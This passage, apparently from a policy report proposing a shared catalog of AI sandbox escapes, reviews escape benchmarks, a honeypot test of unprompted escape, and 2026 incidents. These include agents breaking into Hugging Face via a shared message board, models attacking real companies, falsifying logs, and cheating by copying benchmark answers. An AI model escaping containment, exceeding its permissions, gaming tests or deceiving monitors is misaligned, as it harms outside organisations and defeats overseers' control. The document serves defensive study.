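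Five attempts per task is also a small sample. If a model succeeds once in five tries, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 4% to 62%. If it never succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as 43%, so one row of zeros doesn't show that a model can't exploit a particular weakness. The averages across several tasks are more reliable.

Many runs cost about a dollar each, so Marchand and colleagues point out that an attacker, or an agent that nobody is controlling, can afford many attempts. If an escape works one time in five and the attempts are independent, ten attempts succeed at least once 89% of the time, for about $10. Success also rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) grew by a constant factor. Saying that an agent cannot escape a sandbox therefore means little without giving the token budget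 and the number of retries.

Some low scores reflect early stopping or refusals rather than inability. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also stopped before using its token budget in 92% of its failures, often after about 20 to 30 commands, and refused a few tasks outright. Claude models kept trying until they ran out of tokens. A version of GPT-5.2 trained to be more persistent might have scored much higher, so the benchmark can underestimate the ability of a model that refuses or stops early.

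### How quickly newer models caught up

Marchand and colleagues updated the paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, and added several newer models. Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once and succeeded in 84% of attempts. As of the March announcement, no model had solved the hardest tasks.

Some of that improvement may come from a larger token budget. The newer models had 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original 2.5 million. But the budget can't explain the whole result, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had the same 100 million tokens and succeeded in 66% and 64% of attempts. A fair measure of progress since Opus 4.5 would require rerunning that model with the larger budget.

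The newer models also often crashed the test environment. Marchand and colleagues found crashes in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs, typically about a sixth of the way through. They also found crashes in 65% of Opus 4.6's failed runs and 47% of GPT-5.5's. The agent couldn't finish after a crash, so some of these runs might otherwise have ended in an escape. In a real deployment, a crash might help defenders because it is much easier to notice than a quiet intrusion.

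In 18 of the crashed runs, the virtual machine stopped responding, usually after an attack on the kernel. The benchmark scores these runs as failures because the agent never submitted the string. But an agent that crashes its host from inside a container has affected something outside its boundary, which is an escape in the broad sense. A catalog that used the benchmark's test for success would leave out such damage.

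All the successful breakouts reported in March used publicly known weaknesses. Marchand and colleagues concluded from this that a correctly configured, up-to-date container was still suitable isolation for models of that time, but advised developers to treat plain Docker, the most common container software, as insufficient by default. The evidence for the first conclusion is thin because every task contained a known weakness, and an agent that finds an easy way out has no reason to search for a new one. The researchers plan separate tests for zero-days. Those tests matter more now that language models have made new flaws easier to find.

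A nearly saturated benchmark can no longer rank the best models very well, but it can still track when cheap models, which anyone can run without safeguards, catch up with them. Smaller and open-weight models had plenty of room to improve in the published results, where DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each succeeded in 16% of attempts. Operators can also use the benchmark to test their defences, by giving a strong agent the 18 tasks and checking whether their monitoring raises an alert in time. This test gets better as the attacking agent improves.

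### What a hint does for an agent

Marchand and colleagues repeated the tasks on GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 with a hint that named the class of weakness or its CVE number. The models still had to work out how to exploit the weakness.

Below about 100,000 tokens, the hint made both models much faster. At larger budgets, Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success on the hard tasks with the hint and used far fewer tokens, while GPT-5 barely improved. Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings when it explored without help, and that the hint may have narrowed its search too early.

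In a simple model of these results, an agent must first identify the weakness, with probability *d*, and then exploit it, with probability *e*. Its chance of escaping without help is *de*. A hint that names the weakness raises *d* to 1, so the chance becomes *e*. Opus 4.5's success rate doubled with the hint, so its *d* on the hard tasks must have been about one half. GPT-5's success rate hardly changed, so with enough tokens it was apparently already finding most of the weaknesses it could exploit. If Marchand and colleagues are right that the hint also narrowed GPT-5's search, the hint lowered *e* too, and GPT-5's true *d* was smaller than this comparison implies.

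An agent using a published catalog would have to check which of the dozens of listed weaknesses applied to its sandbox, whereas the hint identified the one that was present. If reading the catalog raised *d* from 0.5 to 0.7, success would rise by 40% instead of doubling. But a fast agent with a large budget could check 40 entries with little effort, and might gain almost as much as it would from the hint.

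The effect may also be larger than the experiment found, for two reasons. The 18 weaknesses were public, most of them for years, so the models' training data probably covered them. An entry on a previously undescribed method would give an agent new information. A full entry would also include more detail than the hint did, including the conditions under which the escape works.

The result weakens one argument for leaving code out of a public catalog. Given little more than the name of a known weakness, Opus 4.5 could often produce the rest of the exploit. Withholding code still protects against people and weaker models, but against strong models, the choice of which weaknesses to name matters more. Naming a weakness that is already famous probably makes little difference.

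Both models are also old by the standards of late 2026. Mythos Preview already succeeds in 84% of attempts without a hint, so even a perfect hint could add only 16 percentage points on these tasks. A better experiment for a catalog's editors would give current models either no help, the whole catalog, or only the relevant entry. It should include some weaknesses discovered after the models' training. The difference in results between no help and the whole catalog would then directly measure uplift for both familiar and new entries.

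### Public tasks, private tasks and contamination

In their statement on the paper's impact, Marchand and colleagues give two reasons why publishing the benchmark should not help attackers. Its tasks use well-known misconfigurations or flaws that the designers deliberately put back, so they reveal no new attacks. They also argue that anyone could already test the same ability by telling a model to break out of an ordinary container, and that a nested sandbox is a safer way to do it.

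The first reason is convincing for individual weaknesses but less so for the benchmark as a whole. The 18 tasks are scored automatically, so someone could use them to train a model to escape better through trial and error, even though each weakness is old. A text catalog would be less useful for this, but one with runnable tests would raise the same concern.

UK AISI can use its private tasks to detect whether a model was trained on the public ones. If a model does much better on the public tasks than on private tasks of similar difficulty, it has probably learned the public tasks themselves.

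Solutions to public tests spread easily. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, had leaked into academic papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a model taking the test could find them through search. In some cases, Opus 4.6 recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Excluding the benchmark from training data would not have prevented this, because the model found what it needed during the test.

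SandboxEscapeBench gives agents no search tool, but the container can reach the internet. One of the four unintended routes depended on a publicly known login key, and the model had memorized both the key and its web address. A model with a budget of 100 million tokens might also look up the benchmark's public repository. Blocking internet access would prevent this in most of the tasks, and checking the transcripts would detect such visits.

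Memorised knowledge distorts the results of an escape test only when it is specific to the test's tasks. A model that has memorised a public kernel exploit can use it on any real machine with the same flaw, so its high score reflects a real risk. The score is misleading if the model has memorised which flaw a particular task contains, because in a real sandbox it would have to find the flaw itself. The held-out tasks should therefore include known weaknesses in unfamiliar settings as well as weaknesses missing from the public set.

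The editors of a shared catalog could likewise publish the entries but keep the test environments private. Operators would still learn which settings to check, and developers would find it harder to train models that pass the tests without being safer.

### Whether models leave a sandbox unprompted

SandboxEscapeBench tells the agent to escape, so it measures ability rather than inclination. A model that can break out of a container might never do so in ordinary work. But Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task, and says that more capable models are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody wrote down.

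Siren, the test that O'Rahilly and Kaviani described on 24 November 2026, measures this inclination. The way out is easy to find, and nobody tells the model to take it. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before releasing them. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 26 weakened sandboxes and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. The useful item outside the sandbox may be a password, a file or an imitation internet service, and some scenarios add a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. Anthropic tested six of its models without its products' usual safeguards.

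*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) says that Siren, a honeypot system, distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5, an earlier model, did so in 25.8%. Under the broad definition of an escape, the rate of reaching outside is what matters, because a sandbox is supposed to prevent that whatever the agent does next. A catalog could record both the escape and any misuse that followed.

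Faisal reports that in a separate Anthropic test of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better, though its researchers think training on examples and practice tasks with boundaries may have contributed. Until the cause is clearer, operators can't assume the next model will behave as well.

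The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the rate of reaching outside. In five of the six models, the rate fell by 23 to 26 percentage points when the researchers removed text that gave the agent broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly. Naming the type of sandbox and listing six rules, one of which told the agent to stop and report when a task needed something it didn't have, cut the rate by 68% to 96%. Removing deadlines and cost warnings changed it by at most six percentage points.

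A tool for reporting weaknesses also helped, by 7 to 33 points. When Anthropic combined the rules and the tool with auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run, each of the six models reached outside the sandbox in at most 3.7% of scenarios. These measures cost very little, and an operator could adopt them without any catalog. But they rely on the agent trying to follow its operator's wishes, and someone who plants instructions in a file can add their own rules. Anthropic also warns that the measures don't replace configuring and patching the sandbox.

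Siren has other limits. Anthropic tested only its own models, so the figures don't show how other companies' models would behave. A model that suspects it is being tested may be more careful than usual, and the BrowseComp case shows that Claude models can sometimes recognise a test.

Neither benchmark measures how often real sandboxes have a gap in the first place. Let *g* be the chance of a gap, *a* the chance that the agent tries to use it, and *s* the chance that it succeeds. The chance of an escape is then

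*g* × *a* × *s*.

SandboxEscapeBench creates the gap, prompts the agent to use it, and measures *s*. Siren also creates the gap but makes it easy to get through, so it mainly measures *a*. A shared catalog would reduce *g* if operators used it to find and close gaps, but it might raise *s* because agents could learn from it what to look for.

For an agent like Mythos Preview, *s* is already 84% on the benchmark's tasks, so a catalog could raise it by a factor of at most 1/0.84, or about 1.19. If *a* stays the same, the catalog would reduce escapes overall as long as it led operators to close more than 16% of their gaps. If the catalog doubled an agent's success, as the hint did for Opus 4.5 on hard tasks, operators would have to close more than half. The calculation assumes that real gaps resemble the 18 tasks, which is most plausible for open settings and known flaws. The case for delaying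 an entry is stronger when the method is newly discovered, because few operators would have closed the gap by the day of publication.

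## What a catalog could have changed in the incidents of mid-2026

A series of incidents that became public from July 2026 onwards gives some evidence of how gaps arise in working systems and who notices them, which SandboxEscapeBench and Siren cannot show. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI went beyond the limits their testers had intended. Nearly all of this happened in cybersecurity tests, often with safeguards turned off to measure a model's full ability, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. But several testers published detailed accounts, which make it possible to consider whether a shared catalog entry would have changed the outcome.

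### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

In the most serious case, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, in sandboxes without direct internet access. Agents could still install software from a package server that OpenAI hosted, and many sandboxes used the same login for it. The server itself could reach the internet. OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report:

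| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | wrote a file to the package server, the earliest case OpenAI has confirmed | no response recorded |
| 12 May | left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file | no response recorded |
| 26 May | reached the internet through the server | around this time, a team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access |
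| 27 June | scanned the research network, which set off an alert | staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | overloaded the server until it failed | staff found that agents had gained administrator rights, and took the server offline |
| 6–7 July | | rebuilt the server, reported a flaw to its maker and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | reached the internet again | no response recorded |
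| 11–13 July | broke into Hugging Face | no response recorded |
| 19 July | used credentials in an unusual way, which set off an alert | staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | | linked the activity to Hugging Face, told the company and disclosed the incident |

A catalog could have helped most with the decision on 27 June. The staff on call had already worked out that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. They needed a rule about what to do next, since better detection would have added little to what they knew. The advice they gave left the run going for another week.

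In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the technical report on 26 August, OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board and its significance. One OpenAI team had seen the board in late May and on-call staff had seen it again in June, but the knowledge had not reached the people who decided to restart the tests.

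The shutdown of 5 July removed the flaw that staff had found and, as a side effect, erased the message board. Agents got back on the internet within about a day of the restart through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same server. On 9 July two of them also gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.

Hugging Face itself noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI took three more days to find evidence that its own agents were involved.

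Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the June run, since staff had already confirmed what was happening. OpenAI also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring by studying this same incident, so catching it is only weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one.

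### What outside investigators found

The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

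Their investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of the June decision comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although the investigators say the company removed nothing important without a note in the text.

The accounts differ on two points. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would be scored, because they had already found a way to produce the answers. OpenAI also says that when it saw agents try to falsify their records, the attempts did not affect the logs its monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The two statements may refer to different records, but a catalog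 entry should name signals in logs that the agent cannot write to.

The message board was itself a shared list of techniques. Agents posted methods, results and working credentials for each other, and according to Wijk and colleagues they reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. This is evidence from a real system that sharing information helps agents achieve more. A public catalog would help them much less, because the board described the exact system they were in and included working logins.

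### Anthropic's search of its old runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 runs, six of which belonged to these incidents.

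In each case, the task was to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden string. The prompt said that there was no internet access, but an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm, had been connected to the internet by mistake:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
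- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package in a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it could reach had noticed anything. Without the search, these incidents might well have stayed unknown.

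The first search also missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic described later. It occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. An AI agent had picked out the runs that might have had internet access but overlooked a set of them. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public internet addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

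The four incidents comprised seven runs, so only about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts came from them. No human team could have read them all. Detection engineers have the same base-rate problem with LOLBAS, on a much smaller scale. Operators could use a catalog to choose which signs to scan for, but they would still need a cheap and reliable reviewer for the matches. Claude is cheap enough, but its reliability is less certain. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

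Anthropic has also changed its view of the causes. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed everything was simulated. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were willing to do harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unmistakable. But Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. A catalog should record the open internet connection as a fact and keep explanations of the models' motives in a separate field that editors can revise.

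### One testing firm and several developers

The same testing firm, Irregular, was involved in other developers' incidents. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that its models had also reached the internet from one of Irregular's environments and broken into a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target. Irregular had told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic.

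Meta confirmed its own case to Fortune (2026). According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access and that the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Meta has published much less than Anthropic or OpenAI. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter asking Meta for a time-stamped account and an explanation of the misconfiguration.

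Google's case became public last. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of these incidents, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test run by Irregular. Google knew about the break-ins by July but disclosed them only in September, after the newspaper asked. Google said the incidents did not warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

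An environment from Irregular was therefore open to the internet by January at the latest, and nobody appears to have noticed until July. If someone had found the January incident promptly and shared it, the other developers could have checked their own tests before the spring. This is the strongest argument for a shared catalog in the series, but a catalog would have helped only if someone had detected the first incident.

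### Tests with an open connection

The other two cases involved connections that the testers had opened deliberately. Frontier Security, a US testing firm, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a benchmark that used software from the UK's AI Security Institute. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that the model found it could reach GitHub, copied the benchmark's public files and searched them for the solutions. Frontier had expected the setup to block outside access. Moonshot did not immediately comment to Reuters, so the public account comes from the tester.

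The UK institute's own incident began on 25 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. The institute had allowed this access so that agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations or otherwise outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

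On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring because the institute had no system for watching the test live.

### Whether any of these was a sandbox break

Public descriptions of these events are inconsistent. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, states that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot all escaped. Irregular denies that Meta's case was a sandbox escape, and AISI denies that its own case was one. A Reuters report, carried as DealStreetAsia's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*, said Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox. But ComplexDiscovery's *Recent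 AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* notes that Frontier clarified on 8 August that GitHub was on the sandbox's list of allowed destinations for maintaining software packages.

The testing organisations use the narrow meaning of "escape", which requires the isolation to fail, while the OECD monitor and many headlines use the broad one. Irregular and AISI have an obvious interest in the narrower meaning, but nothing in the published record contradicts their accounts of the facts. By that meaning, only OpenAI's own incident was a sandbox break. Under the broad definition of an escape, all of them count, and the four classes separate them fairly well:

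| Incident | Class of escape | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents leave notes on the package server | permitted channel | agents could write to a server that they needed only for installing software |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet and Hugging Face | broken isolation software | unknown flaws in the package server |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models in Irregular's environments | misconfigured boundary | an internet connection that should have been closed |
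| Kimi K3 copies the benchmark's files | permitted channel | an allowed website also held the answers |
| UK AISI's exercise | permitted channel | agents used open internet access against outsiders |

The second row doesn't quite fit its class, because the flaws were in a package server and not in the container software. But that server helped keep the agents off the internet. In a separate attempt, an agent planted material on the server that OpenAI's testing software might later have run. If it had, the agent would have escaped through a trusted program, but OpenAI found no sign that this happened. One incident can therefore need entries in three of the four classes, which is a good reason to organise a catalog by method.

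The AISI case is the hardest to classify. A catalog should exclude cases where the user deliberately switched the boundary off, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. However, according to OpenAI's account, the prompt listed which networks were part of the exercise and named several systems that were not. AISI had therefore set a written boundary without enforcing it, so the case belongs in the catalog as a borderline one.

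The label also affects which fix an organisation chooses. ComplexDiscovery cites a law firm's warning that organisations may choose the wrong fix if they treat these incidents as one kind of failure. A company that read only the OECD entry might buy stronger sandbox software, which would not have closed a connection somebody had left open.

### What a shared entry would have changed

An entry can change an outcome only if it exists before the incident, the operator reads it, and the operator then does something differently. These are judgements about how likely that was:

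| Incident | Prevention | Earlier detection | Search of old logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | unlikely | likely, if the entry had included a rule for stopping | likely to have found the activity in May |
| Irregular's environments | possible, with a check before each run | likely | this is how Anthropic found its cases |
| Kimi K3 | likely | possible | possible, for earlier cheating |
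| UK AISI | possible | by up to three days | AISI is auditing past tests |

Prevention is the weakest argument for a catalog. OpenAI's agents got out through unknown flaws, which no catalog could have listed. In Irregular's case, everyone involved already knew that a sealed environment should have no internet connection. An entry repeating this would have added nothing by itself, but it might have helped if it included a standard test to run before each evaluation, much as Atomic Red Team turns ATT&CK techniques into routine tests. Kimi K3 is the exception, because Anthropic's experience with BrowseComp had already shown that models find published answers to benchmarks. A tester who had read an entry about it could have blocked one repository.

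The AISI incident complicates the case for a catalog, because a public warning did not change the test. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion four days before AISI's exercise began, and AISI still went ahead with open internet access. It later wrote that it had been too slow to reassess the risk as models improved. But OpenAI's first notice described a flaw in a package server, which AISI could reasonably have thought irrelevant to an exercise that allowed internet access. A catalog entry that described the agents' behaviour, attacking outsiders to finish a difficult task, would have been harder to dismiss.

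Earlier detection is more promising, because a catalog can list the effect of a zero-day even though it can't list the flaw itself. Internet traffic from a sandbox that should have none looks much the same whether the agent used a new flaw, an old one or a setting left open. A rule that flags such traffic could have matched at OpenAI on 26 May, 46 days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. The rule would have needed a record of which runs were supposed to be offline, because OpenAI allowed some runs limited internet access.

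OpenAI's staff noticed the problem in May and again in June, but the runs continued. To change the outcome, a catalog entry would have needed to include an instruction to stop. Even stopping might only have delayed the intrusion, since agents found another way out almost as soon as OpenAI restarted its tests in July. Stopping in May would probably have achieved more than stopping in June. OpenAI reports that the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model it had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available, so each week of delay gave the model more chances to learn this behavior.

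In a later step, on 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's network gained control of a machine through a kernel flaw that already had a CVE number. They found published exploit code and adapted it. Patching the flaw promptly would have closed that route without a new catalog. The episode also supports leaving working exploit code out of a public catalog.

Searching old logs is the best-supported use of a catalog, because such searches actually happened. OpenAI's disclosure was a news announcement with no list of signals, and Anthropic still found three incidents within three days. Willison records that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, also searched its records after outside researchers reported OpenAI agents on other public wikis. It found unauthorised edits and hundreds of thousands of data queries. A catalog entry with precise signals would make such searches easier for organisations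 with fewer staff than Anthropic, and might have prevented the omission in Anthropic's first search.

A collection of incidents can also show a pattern that is hard to see in any one of them, such as agents misbehaving when a task is or seems impossible. In OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, Claude turned to the internet after it failed to reach its intended target. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that the exercise could not be solved within its limits. AISI cautions that agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the cause. But checking that a task can be solved takes little effort, and the advice would apply to every operator who tests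 agents.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, and wants companies to track such incidents systematically. Many of the 44 may not involve containment. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The same doubt applies to a catalog, which mainly helps people choose and test such controls.

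### A model entry

The misconfigured test environment is the best subject for a sample entry, because three developers and the testing firm have given consistent accounts of it. Most of the fix comes from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which sets out the practices Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow when they use its models with reduced safeguards.

| Field | Entry |
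|---|---|
| Name | Live internet access in a test environment meant to be sealed |
| Class | Misconfigured boundary |
| What started it | The agent's own pursuit of its task |
| Condition | Machines in the environment can reach the internet although the operator believes they cannot. The risk is higher if the intended target is unreachable or shares its name with a real organisation. |
| Known cases | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models in environments run by Irregular, the earliest in January 2026 |
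| Signals | Public internet addresses in network logs or transcripts; written reasoning in which the model considers whether its target is real |
| Response | Stop every run in the environment, keep the logs, tell the testing firm and the affected organisations, and search all earlier runs |
| Fix | Block outside connections by default and verify this before each test. Confirm that the task can be solved, state what is out of bounds, and monitor runs as they happen. |
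| Evidence grade | Realized: the developers confirmed real effects outside the test |

The grade uses ATLAS's term in the wider sense proposed earlier, since ATLAS requires a threat actor. The fix includes rewording the prompt because Anthropic had incorrectly told Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic now recommends an instruction not to use the internet, which still applies if someone has left a connection open.

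The entry doesn't name the exact setting that was wrong, a detail LOLBAS or CVE would normally supply, because none of the companies has published it. A program therefore can't search a configuration file for it. An operator can instead try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the agent starts. This may be the better check because it works whatever the cause. It would not have caught the problem at OpenAI, where the sandboxes had no direct connection and agents had to find a flaw first. To catch that, an operator would need the signals in the entry and someone with the authority to stop the run.

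Publishing this entry would barely help a human attacker. An agent that had read it might test sooner whether a supposedly sealed environment is sealed, but the models in these incidents found the open connection without it.

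## How the Frontier Model Forum shares information in private

No company has published the exact setting that left Irregular's test environments open to the internet. Companies may share such details more readily with one another than with the public, and six of the largest AI developers already have an agreement to do so. They belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that began in July 2023 with a mandate to build secure channels for sharing information about AI risks. A catalog of escapes could use such a channel for details too sensitive to publish.

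### What the six companies agreed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the voluntary agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what to share and which legal protections they needed. The Forum had also tried private briefings, for example on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that Anthropic had published.

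Members can share three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities: flaws that compromise the safety, security or intended working of a frontier model, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
- Threats: attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, including who might try and what technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

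The agreement also limits what a member may do with the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety and security. They include testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents, and finding weaknesses in the member's own systems. A company that learns about a rival's new capability therefore may not use the report to build a better product. This limit seems hard to enforce, because engineers who read the report will still know what the rival's model can do when they work on their own products.

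The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but it describes them only in outline. Regulators may suspect rivals of coordinating when they exchange information about unreleased products. The narrow categories and permitted uses presumably help the companies show that they are discussing safety.

### What outsiders can check

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which could help either a defender or an attacker. By May the Forum was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

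These claims are plausible, but neither document names a specific improvement or gives the number of reports members exchanged. The Certutil entry in LOLBAS links to eight detection rules that readers can judge for themselves, whereas outsiders have to trust the Forum's account of its own members' work. Without revealing any secrets, the Forum could publish the number of reports in each category, how quickly they reached the other members, and how many led to a fix.

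### Sharing, reporting and response

The May brief argues that people often confuse three activities, and that a system designed for one will work badly for another:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | continuously | after an event that meets a set threshold | as soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Between whom | companies, researchers and governments, in all directions | usually from a company to an authority | the company's own teams and those affected |
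| Purpose | learning and prevention | oversight | containing the damage and recovering |

If OpenAI had warned other developers when its staff noticed the agents' message board in May, that would have been information sharing. Its later notice to the European authorities was incident reporting, and taking its package server offline was incident response.

The Forum wants mandatory reporting to be narrow, with near misses and early warning signs shared voluntarily. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report. That concern is reasonable, but the companies raising it are the ones that would have to report. A broad exemption could let them discuss a serious incident among themselves and tell nobody else. A law could avoid both problems by basing the duty on the incident itself, so that discussing it at the Forum neither creates nor removes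 the duty.

The Forum itself does not take part in mandatory reporting, according to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop talk.

### Where an escape would fit

The Forum's first two categories concern flaws in models and attacks on them, whereas an escape is a failure of the boundary around the model. The closest category to an escape is "capabilities of concern", which includes model autonomy and would cover a finding that a new model can break out of containers. A test environment with an open internet connection is neither a capability nor a flaw in a model, although members could stretch the categories to include it.

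Under the agreement, a member that received a report of an escape could use it to check its own systems, improve its monitoring and prepare a response. But the agreement doesn't clearly call for members to send such reports. Adding a fourth category of shared information, for containment failures, would fix this.

Mandatory reporting has a similar gap. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that California officials decided the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's reporting threshold. AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* concludes that the laws in Illinois and New York would not have required a report either. The European rules did lead to a notice, but GovAI points out that they don't require an independent investigation.

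It is unclear whether members used the exchange during the mid-2026 incidents, which involved four of the six members. In the published accounts, warnings came through other channels. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, and OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular five days after Anthropic had found its incidents. An alert to all members could have prevented that delay. Members may have spoken privately earlier, since a confidential exchange leaves no public record if it works as intended.

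*Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) relays an Axios report from September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Some came from deliberate testing, and many had not become public. Forum members would have to sort that many episodes before sharing them, and a catalog's classes would give them a common way to do it.

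### Other possible hosts

MITRE's AI Incident Sharing has accepted reports since October 2024. MITRE (2024) describes it as covering "attacks or accidents", so an escape with no attacker qualifies, though it would not qualify as a technique in ATLAS. An organisation that submits a report is considered for the trusted group that receives the anonymised data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense based the reports on STIX, a standard format that many security tools can read. In their May 2026 update on the wider project, Cunningham and Dotter don't say how many incidents have been shared.

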